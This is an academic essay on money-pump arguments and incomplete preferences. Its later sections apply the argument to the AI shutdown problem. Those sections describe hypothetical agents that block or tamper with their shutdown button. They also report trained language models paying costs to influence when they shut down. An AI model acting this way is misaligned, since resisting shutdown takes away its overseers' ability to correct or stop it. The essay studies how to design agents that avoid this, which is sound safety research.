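Precaution doesn't help with another tree, which goes back to Hammond, because both first choices carry the same risk. B− is the dry ticket with a fee of 0.5. The agent first chooses either the pair A and B or the pair A+ and B−, then picks one option from that pair. If it chooses the first pair, it may take A, although it could have had A+. If it chooses the second, it may take B−, although it could have had B. But the agent's preferences don't require either mistake, and an exploiter might only swap one ticket for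 the other.

An agent with inertia that already holds A+ chooses the pair containing A+ and keeps its ticket. But if it holds nothing and the tickets are gifts, all four options are better than its status quo under both models. Inertia then gives it no guidance, and it may choose the first pair and take A.

### Four offers and one payment

Gustafsson thinks his Precaution Money Pump, a series of offers, forces a loss. In terms of the earlier tickets, the agent holds the rain ticket and knows it will get up to four offers. Accepting an offer ends the series.

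| Offer | Result if the agent accepts | Expected value under π₁ | Expected value under π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain ticket, less 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Rain ticket, less 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Dry ticket | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Dry ticket, less 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| None accepted | Rain ticket | 3 | 1 |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4, it has no preference between the rain ticket and the dry ticket minus 0.5, so it might end up with either.

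At offer 3, it can have the dry ticket for free. If it declines, it might have to pay a fee for the same ticket, and it can't get anything it prefers to the dry ticket. Precaution therefore requires it to accept.

So at offer 2 the agent chooses between the rain ticket less 1 and the dry ticket. It has no preference between them, so it might choose either. At offer 1, it can pay 0.5. If it declines, it might end up paying 1, and it can't get anything it prefers to the rain ticket less 0.5. Precaution therefore requires it to pay, although it could have kept its ticket for free by declining all four offers.

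Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent can either pay a large sum at once or face many such series with gradually smaller payments. The rain agent's gaps are robust enough for this, because charging the same fee for both tickets doesn't change the difference between them.

The argument works only if a gap between two options survives a small fee on either one. Gustafsson takes "gap" to mean, in part, that it survives a fee on at least one option. He then assumes that if two options are hard enough to compare that the gap survives a fee on one, it also survives some fee on the other. An agent with many models can't escape the argument at this step. Its gap between the rain and dry tickets, for example, survives any fee below 2 on either ticket.

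Gustafsson assumes only that the agent trusts its own rationality at points it can reach rationally, so the objection that an agent needn't trust its rationality after an irrational choice also does little to weaken his argument. He supposes that the agent can reach all four offers without choosing irrationally, and shows that declining offer 3 would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. He repeats the argument for the first three offers and then for the first two, and concludes that declining offer 1 is irrational.

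### How much caution is reasonable?

Gustafsson defends precaution in two ways. The simpler defence is that an agent that declines offer 3 might end up with a worse version of the dry ticket but can't end up with anything it prefers to the dry ticket. He admits that this is slightly less conclusive than his other argument.

This defence seems to treat a preferential gap as indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the two tickets, even a tiny risk of a fee would be a reason to take the dry ticket now. But under π₁ the rain ticket is worth 2 more than the dry ticket, so under that model the agent could gain by declining.

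Let q be the probability that the agent would make the mistake of accepting offer 4 after declining offer 3. Accepting offer 3 is worth 1 under π₁ and 3 under π₂, while declining it is worth 3 − 2.5q under π₁ and 1 + 1.5q under π₂. The unanimity rule therefore requires the agent to accept offer 3 only if q is above 0.8. If q is below 0.8, the agent has no preference between accepting and declining.

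The same is true of the first payment. Suppose the agent would accept offer 3, and let r be the probability that it would accept offer 2. Paying 0.5 at offer 1 is better than declining under both models only if r is above 5/6. So an agent that has foresight and follows the unanimity rule doesn't have to pay unless it thinks it will very likely pay 1 at the next offer.

Gustafsson's other defence doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to make the later choice. Applied to offers 3 and 4, it has five steps:

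1. Suppose the agent declines the dry ticket and then takes it with a fee. This sequence of choices is irrational.
2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the choices in an irrational sequence is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, accepting offer 4 isn't irrational, because the agent has no preference between its two remaining options.
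4. So declining offer 3 is irrational if the agent then accepts offer 4.
5. Whether declining offer 3 is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so it is irrational in any case.

This applies even to an agent that is certain it would keep the rain ticket at offer 4. Gustafsson considers an agent that can predict its own choice because it knows it has a tie-breaking rule. He replies that his argument assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. The agent's prediction would block the argument only if breaking the rule were irrational, which Separability excludes.

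Gustafsson also reports an objection to the second step, in which Rabinowicz considers an agent undecided between complete rankings. One ranking supports swapping A+ for B, and another supports swapping B for A. Rabinowicz thinks that neither trade is irrational on its own but making both is, because every ranking places A+ above A. He adds that the agent might be confident at the start that it would keep B.

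Gustafsson replies that a requirement on sequences can't guide an agent if it never rules out anything the agent does at a particular moment. Elga made a similar point about refusing both of his bets. This is a good reason to doubt that such a requirement would help an agent with no other way of choosing. But an agent can have a policy for handling gaps in its preferences even if rationality doesn't require it to follow that policy.

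### The same offers to an agent with inertia

An agent with inertia that holds the rain ticket declines all four offers. Offers 1 and 2 would leave it with the same ticket and less money. Offers 3 and 4 would lower its expected value under π₁.

Foresight doesn't change this. The agent predicts that it would keep the rain ticket at offer 4, so at offer 3 it has no preference between accepting and declining, and it declines by inertia. It also declines offers 1 and 2, because it would be paying for a ticket it expects to keep anyway. It ends up with the rain ticket and pays nothing. It goes against precaution only at offer 3.

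The agent's view of inertia determines which of Gustafsson's premises it rejects. If the agent thinks giving up its ticket for something it doesn't prefer is irrational, it would blame the loss on accepting offer 4 and reject Gustafsson's claim that only preferences between the remaining options should guide a choice.

Whether it would also violate the exact wording of Separability is less clear, because what the agent holds is a fact about the present, not a branch it can no longer reach. The conflict is clearer if the agent's status quo is a plan it adopted earlier.

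Bewley treats inertia as optional, so an agent that abandoned it at offer 4 wouldn't be irrational. An agent that accepts this can keep Separability but must reject another premise, most naturally Rational Decomposition. It can then hold that declining the dry ticket and later paying extra for it is a bad combination, although neither choice is irrational on its own.

Neither position leads to a loss in this series, so the series gives no reason to think inertia is a defect. Inertia has drawbacks elsewhere, since it can make the agent refuse both of Elga's bets. Its effect also depends on what counts as the status quo. If the agent held nothing and each outcome in the table were a gift, a myopic agent with inertia would accept the first gift, the rain ticket less 0.5, because it beats having nothing. A plan to wait for the rain ticket would prevent this, but only if the agent treated that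 plan as its status quo.

The outcome of the original series depends largely on how the agent chooses when it has no preference. Suppose it foresees its later choices and compares each offer with what it expects to get if it declines.

| What the agent does at a gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps what it holds | Rain ticket |
| Always follows π₁ | Rain ticket |
| Always follows π₂ | Dry ticket |
| Tosses a fair coin | Ends with a worse version of a ticket it could have had, with probability 13/16 |
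| Follows precaution | Rain ticket, less 0.5 |

The coin-tossing agent does badly because it accepts offer 1 half the time, offer 2 a quarter of the time and offer 4 a sixteenth of the time. Three of the other policies avoid loss. The agent that follows precaution is certain to pay, although precaution is meant to protect it.

### Never taking less than one has turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes the rule that agents with incomplete preferences should never choose an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. In the short series, an agent that has given up A+ can keep B but can't take A.

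The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict its later choices. Suppose the rule forbids Y because the agent turned down X, which it prefers to Y. Because its preferences are transitive, any option worse than Y is also worse than X, so the rule forbids that option too. The rule therefore never excludes an option while allowing a worse one. An agent with foresight can also avoid any choice point at which every option is worse than something it has turned down.

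Thornley claims that this makes the agent immune to all money pumps for completeness. In Gustafsson's series, the rule blocks two of the losing choices. At offer 4, the agent has already turned down a free dry ticket, so it won't take one with a fee. At offer 2, it has already declined to pay 0.5, so it won't pay 1. So if it declines offer 1, it will end up with the rain ticket or the dry ticket, without a fee.

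This reverses what precaution recommends. Declining offer 1 can now lead to something better than the rain ticket less 0.5, namely the free rain ticket, and can't lead to anything worse. So an agent that follows both Thornley's rule and precaution declines offer 1.

The rule alone doesn't guarantee this, because at offer 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. If it expects to toss a coin at offer 3, declining offer 1 is worth 2 under both models, while paying is worth 2.5 under π₁ and 0.5 under π₂, so its preferences would permit the payment. To be immune, it must also either refuse anything worse than an outcome it can still reach by following an available plan, or predict what it will do under the rule and then use precaution.

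Thornley's rule works when the four tickets in Hammond's tree are gifts, a case where keeping current holdings doesn't. An agent that chooses the pair A and B has turned down A+, so the rule forbids it from then choosing A. But the agent has to remember what it turned down, whereas an agent with ordinary inertia only has to know what it holds.

### Does the past give the agent a reason?

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that even the agents with foresight in Gustafsson's arguments follow Decision-Tree Separability, and that this amounts to assuming they have no memory. Gustafsson answers a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum that he doesn't assume agents have bad memories. He argues that an agent that remembers turning down A+ still has no reason to refuse A once A+ is gone, because B isn't better than A.

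Gustafsson calls Thornley's proposal a form of resolute choice that he had already criticised in his book under the name "the Conservative Approach". He says his case for completeness consists of the money pump and a defence of Separability, and that the defence rules out Thornley's rule.

The agent has no preference-based reason to take A or to refuse it, but it must do one or the other. *Choices without preferences* analyzes rational choice with incomplete preferences, including the sunk cost effect, and makes the appeal to sunk costs look less decisive. Letting the past decide is wasteful if it makes the agent give up something it prefers, which doesn't happen at a preferential gap, where the agent prefers neither option.

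This answer gives a reason to follow the rule, but it doesn't show that breaking the rule is irrational. If it isn't, Gustafsson can still use his five-step argument, and Thornley's agent must reject one of the other premises, just as Bewley's agent must.

Gustafsson also points out that an agent can avoid these money pumps by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them can't by itself justify Thornley's rule. This is a fair objection to the claim that agents must follow the rule. But the same reasoning also weakens the case for completeness, because if a rule for choosing at gaps prevents the loss too, the agent doesn't have to fill the gaps to avoid it.

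Filling the gaps in an agent's preferences needn't be impossibly laborious. Gustafsson thinks of a preference as a disposition to rank two options when one compares them. Like a calculator, the agent needs a procedure for producing answers, not a stored list of them. But the rain agent already has such a procedure, and it sometimes ranks neither option above the other. To get a ranking every time, the agent would need weights for its models, which it doesn't have.

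### What agents should do and what they will do

Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires completeness, it doesn't follow that capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. Thornley distinguishes these claims because writers on AI safety often use money pumps to make predictions. They argue that agents which can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies and therefore look like expected-utility maximisers. Many then predict that these agents will seek power or resist being shut down.

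Thornley objects that the "coherence theorems" these writers cite don't establish the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they don't show what happens to an agent that violates those axioms. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

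Gustafsson tries to connect incompleteness with losses, but his argument relies on principles such as Separability, so it isn't a theorem about how agents behave. His arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the other three don't apply to agents with preferential gaps.

To predict that capable agents will have complete preferences, one would have to show that they will follow these principles or that something else will fill the gaps in their preferences. Pressure to avoid losing money isn't enough, because an agent with inertia declines all four offers and loses nothing. Even if the agent violates a requirement of rationality, whoever trains it or trades with it has no loss to correct in that series.

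Gustafsson thinks Thornley's proposal gives up both Separability and consequentialism, and he replies that he doesn't see why consequentialism would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. This is a reason to apply the same standard of rationality to both kinds of agent, but it doesn't show that either will meet it. Gustafsson also distinguishes the standard from whether agents meet it when he answers another objection to his argument by saying that "lots of people may be irrational".

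## Resolute choice and trammelling in artificial agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent with preferential gaps avoids a loss across Gustafsson's four offers if it keeps to a plan. Philosophers have argued about this kind of resolve since the 1980s, mostly in cases where the agent has to turn down something it wants. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have worried that keeping to plans may also lead an agent to start behaving as if its gaps had disappeared. They call this trammelling, and they care about it because one proposal for making AI systems safe depends on the gaps.

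### What a resolute agent gains

Edward McClennen's practical argument for resolute choice, set out most fully in 1990, is that an agent that keeps to its plans does better by its own standards than one that doesn't. For example, if the dean's candidate is sophisticated, he pays the dean to go away, whereas a resolute candidate declines every offer and keeps the full professorship without paying anything.

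At the last offer, the resolute candidate has to turn down an assistant professorship that he prefers to his current job. David Gauthier defended this kind of choice in 1996. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, he argued that following the plan still leaves the agent better off than it would have been without the plan. The candidate would have paid the fee without his plan.

Gustafsson replies that this comparison is out of date by the last offer. The candidate is then choosing between his job and one he likes better, rather than between keeping his job for free and keeping it for a fee, so the plan no longer serves his ends. Gauthier's argument explains why someone would want to be resolute, but not why they should turn down the better job once they can have it.

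Other accounts of resolve are meant to explain how an agent can keep to a plan without acting against its preferences. In one of McClennen's versions, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so the later offers no longer tempt it. Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences still look irrational, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show. On another account, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that someone who has made a plan is still able to break it.

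He also objects that both accounts rely on an option the original decision tree didn't contain, namely changing one's preferences or tying one's hands. If the tree does contain that option, one can make it costly enough that the agent rejects it and faces the original money pump again.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, or about not becoming a money pump, and so count taking the better job after breaking a plan as a worse outcome. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, since whatever the agent could have had earlier is now a sunk cost. He admits that this substantially restricts what an agent can rationally prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory wouldn't include the restriction. A defender of resolute choice could reasonably reject it.

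### When the later option is only unranked

Keeping to a plan is easier to justify when the agent has no preference for leaving it. Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to leave it. He accepts that his objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply to this approach. He also says that the approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if rationality requires the approach.

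Gustafsson's remaining objection, which he also makes to Thornley's rule, is that once the better alternative is gone, the agent has lost its reason for ruling out the worse one, so leaving the plan wouldn't be irrational. This counts against anyone who says the agent must keep to its plan. But the agent can avoid the loss by keeping to its plan, as long as doing so is rationally permitted, and the objection doesn't show that it isn't.

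An agent that follows the unanimity rule never needs a stronger kind of resolve if it foresees its options and updates model by model. Unless a surprise changes its options or its models, an undominated plan never requires it to turn down something it prefers. Suppose such a plan had it choose c at some later point, which every model considers possible, although by then it would prefer d. By the earlier result on dynamic consistency, it would already prefer a plan that differs only in choosing d there, so the original plan would be dominated. The arguments about McClennen's theory are mostly about agents like the dean's candidate and the Γ-maximin agent, which have no such guarantee.

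### Agents that don't mind when they shut down

The question arose for AI because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that pursues its goals well but neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. In 2023, Thornley first proposed giving the agent a preferential gap between shutting down sooner and later. An agent with complete preferences could be neutral between the two only if they were exactly tied, so a slight improvement to the longer life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the shorter one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. A preferential gap can remain after either improvement. In the current form of the proposal, Thornley (2025) recommends training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts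 down. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

For example, suppose an agent has a shutdown button that will probably stop it early. If the agent leaves the button alone, it achieves 1 if it stops early and 3 if it stops late, and the chance of stopping late is 0.1. If it spends some effort on blocking the button, it achieves 0 or 2 instead, but the chance of stopping late rises to 0.9. An ordinary maximiser compares expected values of 1.2 and 1.8 and blocks the button. Thornley's agent assigns one weight to stopping early and another to stopping late, and doesn't change these weights between options. It leaves the button alone because that is better whether it stops early or late. This is similar to the unanimity rule, with shutdown times in place of models.

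### The committee and its contract

Wentworth's picture of incomplete preferences as a committee applies here, with one member for each possible shutdown time. In *Why subagents?*, he claimed that an agent run by a committee whose members each have a veto need not waste anything. He and David Lorell retract this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), and argue that the members would sign a contract that removes the gaps in the agent's preferences.

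In their example, two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. They will receive three offers to trade their current pizza for another, and either can veto a trade. Both like cheese least and sausage most, and prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David likes anchovy better than pepperoni or mushroom, while John likes it less than either. The pair therefore has gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni.

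Wentworth and Lorell propose that John sometimes gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy, and that David sometimes gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. A random draw at the start decides who gives up which veto, with probabilities set so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

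Suppose the pair starts with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, they would end up with anchovy less often than before. So John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 2/3.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it, no contract | Chance with the contract |
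|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract raises each person's expected utility from about 3.23 to 3.28. If David had also given up his veto for certain, both would still have gained, but John would have gained seven times as much as David.

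If David gives up his veto, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he doesn't, the gap between pepperoni and anchovy remains, but it has no more effect than a tie, since both rank below sausage and above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, in general, a gap matters only if some option is unranked against two others, one of which is ranked above the other, and that in that case a contract of this kind can make every member better off. They conclude that the committee has an incentive to keep contracting until its preferences are equivalent to a single utility function.

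For Thornley's proposal, this would mean that the members favoring early shutdown might make a deal with those favoring late shutdown. The agent would then sometimes try to get its shutdown button pressed and sometimes try to prevent it.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A member might also want a topping it doesn't like because it can trade it for a better one later, in which case the utilities in the table are wrong. The members might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no contract they all find attractive. This matters most for an agent with many models, because its committee members differ in their beliefs. But members who disagree about probabilities can also bet with each other, so other contracts may become possible.

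In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. That rule does miss gains, as in the earlier case where the agent holds A, refuses to trade it for B, and so never reaches A+. But an agent that compares whole plans can see that both models rank making both swaps above keeping A, so it needs no contract to reach A+. This answers the claim that incomplete preferences lead to waste, but it does not answer the other half of the argument. The agent that compares plans makes the same swaps as the committee with a contract, so perhaps the gaps in its preferences have stopped mattering in the same way.

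### Petersen's rule for choosing plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that is meant to avoid waste while keeping the gaps in the agent's preferences. It builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule of Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then eliminates anything it finds exactly as good as an eliminated option. Under the unanimity rule, the second step changes nothing, because tied options have the same expected value under every model.

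Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a condition about the past. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. On the route from A+ to B to A, an agent that has reached B finds both B and A acceptable, but it can't take A because A was worse than A+ at the start. The condition only decides between plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never has to choose against its current preferences.

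The rule protects several kinds of agent. Under certainty, a naive agent that follows it can reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start, and no others. The same consistency between earlier and later judgements holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Sophisticated agents need an extra step, because ordinary backward induction gives no answer at a gap. Petersen borrows a procedure from Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into one version for each choice it might make at the gap, solves each version, and picks the solution it likes best. This procedure can still lead to a dominated outcome when combined with Strong Maximality, but not when combined with Petersen's rule, even when probabilities depend on the agent's plans. Petersen thinks no proof is necessary for resolute agents, since they carry out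 the plan they chose at the start.

Petersen proves these results for agents that can't rank outcomes but have a single probability for each event. The consistency he proves for naive agents may also be too weak for an agent with many models. In the earlier ticket tree, each sale at 31 belongs to some undominated plan, so an agent that chooses again from those plans after hearing the news might sell whatever the news is and lose 9. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which plan it chose as well as which plans were acceptable.

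### Offers that the agent never considered

Petersen asks whether agents that follow the rule lose their gaps over a long series of choices. He counts an agent as trammelled if repeated choice shrinks the set of options it may choose from. He and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree, because it chooses a whole plan at the start and every acceptable plan is open to it. Their example is a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was free to choose either at the start.

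Trammelling can happen when the decision tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought. Suppose the agent takes B in what it believes is a final choice between A+ and B, and someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A. Petersen extends the rule so that the agent never takes something worse than what it knew it could have had. The agent must therefore keep B, although it has no preference between B and A. If the surprise had only added new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, its choice would have remained as free as before.

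Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the outcomes fall into comparability classes, so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but cannot rank outcomes from different classes. Since outcomes in different classes are not comparable, nothing beats the best outcome in each class. The rule excludes only outcomes that something else beats, so it never excludes these. However many choices the agent faces, it can therefore still choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that the tree contains no chance events.

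This fits Thornley's proposal well. If an agent can rank any two trajectories of the same length but no two of different lengths, the trajectories of each length form a class, and the best trajectory in each class always remains open to the agent.

Petersen's result doesn't fit the rain agent, whose options don't fall into classes. The agent can rank either ticket against having nothing, but it can't rank the rain ticket against the dry ticket. Another of Petersen's results does carry over. The agent stays free to choose among options that it can't rank against one another, provided that no other option beats them.

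### What the disputants mean by trammelling

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth wrote that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent somehow picks a plan at the first moment, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He doesn't think it helps that other plans were permissible. If an agent settles on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it may actively stop people from pressing the button.

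Petersen answered that what an agent chooses doesn't show what it prefers. An agent that can choose from A, A+ and B may take B today and A+ tomorrow, so it doesn't prefer B to A+. Thornley's proposal depends on the agent seeing several outcomes as permissible, because the agent then has no reason to make one of them more likely than another. But Petersen agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to provide that safety.

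Thornley's view is between these two. He thinks agents with incomplete preferences must be resolute to avoid being money-pumped, and that resolute agents do get trammelled when they face money pumps. An agent that will end up with A+ or B but never with A behaves as if it were indifferent between A+ and B and preferred both to A. But he says this might not be a preference in the full sense, because the agent might not pay anything to make B more likely than A.

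Wentworth and Thornley use "trammelling" to describe how an agent behaves within a decision tree, while Petersen uses it to describe which options the agent regards as open. Trammelling in the behavioural sense is hard to avoid, because an agent with complete preferences could often have followed the same undominated plan. In Petersen's sense, an agent can avoid it completely if it knows its tree. Wentworth's worry is whether the agent would spend resources on getting one outcome instead of the other, which neither definition settles.

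Thornley argues that trammelled agents still wouldn't resist shutdown. Resisting, such as by blocking the shutdown button, takes time and energy, so it leaves the agent with less at every trajectory length. The agent therefore already prefers not to resist, and trammelling only fills gaps in its preferences without reversing existing ones. This seems right as long as resistance uses resources the agent could use elsewhere. An agent with idle computing time might be able to tamper with its button without giving anything up, and it would have no preference against doing so.

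Another difficulty is that an agent sometimes has to cross a gap to get something better. An agent that holds A and can reach A+ only through B must swap A for B to avoid a dominated plan. If A and B stood for outcomes with the button unpressed and pressed, avoiding dominated plans would give the agent a reason to affect the button. Petersen replies that the agent may still stop at B, so the rule doesn't force it to end up on either side of the gap. That is true, but the rule does force the agent to leave A.

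Even an agent whose gaps had all disappeared wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because a utility function can depend on what the agent does as well as on the resulting state of the world. For example, a trading program could get a utility of 1 for copying a successful trader when the trade is legal and for doing nothing when it isn't, and 0 otherwise. It would have complete preferences and nobody could exploit it by its own standards, but it would have no reason to seek power. In practice, though, it is easier to train agents to care about results, because a developer can measure a program's profits every day but may take years to find out whether a trade was legal.

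### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments, reported in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by training simple agents to move around small grids. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes this kind of design, in which an agent can make the game longer by moving onto a button. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers measured whether agents were Useful, meaning that they did well relative to what is possible at each game length, and Neutral, meaning that they were equally likely to choose each length.

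The training method reduces an agent's reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Suppose an agent plays two rounds that it can't tell apart. In each round it gets 1 for doing as well as possible at the length it chooses, but the second reward is cut by 10% if it repeats the first length. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.9 in total. One that chooses by tossing a fair coin repeats itself half the time and averages 1.95. The best policy is therefore to randomise between lengths and do as well as possible at each one. The agents in the 2024 experiments learned to be both Useful and Neutral, but they were far simpler than the systems the proposal is meant for.

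In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the same method on more capable agents, including language models. The gaps didn't make the grid agents less competent. On tests not seen in training, these agents were 11% more Useful than ordinarily trained agents with one standard training algorithm and 17% more Useful with another.

An earlier abstract by Cullen and colleagues reported a test in which language models could pay a cost to influence when they shut down. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. But the researchers later found that the order of the answer options partly explained some of their language-model results. According to an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on 7 October 2026, they repeated the experiments with four larger models, randomized the order of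 the options and let the models reason before answering. They report that the trained models were again Neutral and Useful in new contexts. The earlier figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even at face value they show that the trained models still paid fairly often.

An agent that chooses at random can still pay. If it has a gap between a short trajectory and a long one that comes with a fee, and it tosses a coin, it pays the fee half the time, like Danan's agent that tosses a coin at every gap. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* therefore claims that an agent never pays, but only when its options are true lotteries, which leave the length uncertain. If paying leaves the agent worse off at every length, it prefers not to pay and doesn't need to toss a coin. Inferring this preference from random choice requires further conditions that Thornley and colleagues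 expect advanced agents to satisfy. Neutrality and Usefulness don't measure whether an agent satisfies them, or whether its gaps would survive a series of trades like the one from A+ to B to A.

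## Testing single steps or whole policies in agents with many models

An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a procedure for acting when its models disagree, and its designer has to decide what the models must agree on. The agent could test every step, and take a step only if doing so is better under every model than taking no further action. Or it could test a whole policy once, and adopt that policy only if its expected value under every model is higher than that of a baseline policy, such as the one the agent already follows.

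### Two steps that pay off only together

Suppose an agent can take step a and then step b. It doesn't see the result of a before it decides whether to take b, and its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the steps it takes. The baseline is to take neither step.

| Policy | Expected value under model 1 | Expected value under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0 | 0 |
| Step a only | −1 | 3 |
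| Step b only | 3 | −1 |
| Both steps | 2 | 2 |

An agent that tests each step and can predict its own choices reasons backwards. Step b adds 3 under model 1 and subtracts 1 under model 2 whether or not the agent has taken a, so the agent knows it will refuse b. Taking a would leave it with only a, which is worth −1 under model 1, so it refuses a too. It ends up with nothing, as an inertial agent does with Elga's bets, even though it predicted its own behaviour perfectly. Over fifty such pairs, it would forgo a gain of 100 under each model.

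A policy-level test compares taking both steps with taking neither. Taking both is better by 2 under both models, so the agent adopts the policy. The test also accepts any series of steps that would pass one at a time, and it protects the agent from a sure loss relative to the baseline.

After a, the agent has to treat the adopted policy as its status quo. Otherwise it refuses b and is left with a alone, which would have failed both tests. Relative to that status quo, dropping b is worth −3 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, so the models disagree and the agent goes on to do b. Some would call this trammelling, since the agent now acts as if it had averaged its models.

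The result also depends on the baseline. If the agent's existing policy is to take a alone, adding b fails the test, and so does giving up a. The agent therefore keeps taking only a, although taking both steps passes easily when the baseline is to do nothing.

### One model throughout, or a different one at each step

So far, we have assumed that one model is right about both steps. Now suppose the agent can't rule out that model 1 is right about a and model 2 is right about b. In that case, each step loses 1, and the pair is worth −2. If instead model 2 is right about a and model 1 is right about b, the pair is worth 6. The pair now fails the policy-level test too, because one possible combination makes it worse than doing nothing.

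A set that contains all such combinations is called rectangular. If payoffs are additive, the lowest value of a series of steps in such a set is the sum of the steps' lowest values. A series can therefore pass only if at least one of its steps would pass alone. That step's guaranteed gain can cover another step's possible loss, but two steps that would each fail alone can no longer hedge each other.

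The right assumption depends on why the agent is uncertain. If a and b are two doses of a drug, and the models disagree about how one patient responds to it, the model that is right on Monday is still right on Tuesday. Using one model for Monday and another for Tuesday would describe a patient who can't exist. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives shared parameters and hidden common factors as typical reasons why a set of models isn't rectangular.

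A rectangular set makes more sense if a depends on this year's harvest, b depends on next year's, and nothing links the two. It also suits an opponent who can adapt. The literature often describes uncertainty as a game in which "nature" chooses the probabilities. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that nature chooses after seeing the agent's action in one form of rectangularity, and before seeing it in a weaker form.

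In an intermediate case, the agent repeats the pair n times and the right model can change at most once. The worst moment for a change is between an a and the following b, which makes that pair worth −2 and leaves the others at 2. The whole series is worth at least 2n − 4, so three pairs pass the test together, although a single pair tested alone fails.

### Safe improvement on a baseline

Researchers in machine learning and operations research study such tests in Markov decision processes. In each state, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy specifies what to do in each state.

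The closest match to the policy-level test comes from Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. Their agent has a baseline policy g and a model estimated from data, with a limit on how wrong the estimate can be for each action in each state. All the models within those limits form Π. The agent looks for the policy f with the largest guaranteed improvement:

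max over f of min over π in Π of [E_π(f) − E_π(g)].

Keeping g scores zero, so the solution is never worse than the baseline under any model in the set.

The usual method at the time was stricter. It accepted a new policy only if the policy's lowest value across the models was at least as high as the baseline's highest. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through the same uncertain state. The new policy is worth 11 under one model and −9 under the other, while the baseline is worth 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 under both models, but this method rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

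The best policy may also have to randomise. In another of their examples, one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second, and a different change does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain, but a fair coin toss between them gains 0.5 on average under each model.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Even for a given f, finding the model in which f does worst relative to g is NP-hard, because the same transition probabilities affect both policies. The problem becomes tractable if the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline. Their approximate algorithm therefore assumes that the estimates for the baseline's actions contain no error.

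In a simulation of customers using a website, this algorithm reliably improved on the baseline and did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. An agent that simply trusted its estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most tests with a simulated battery that buys and sells energy.

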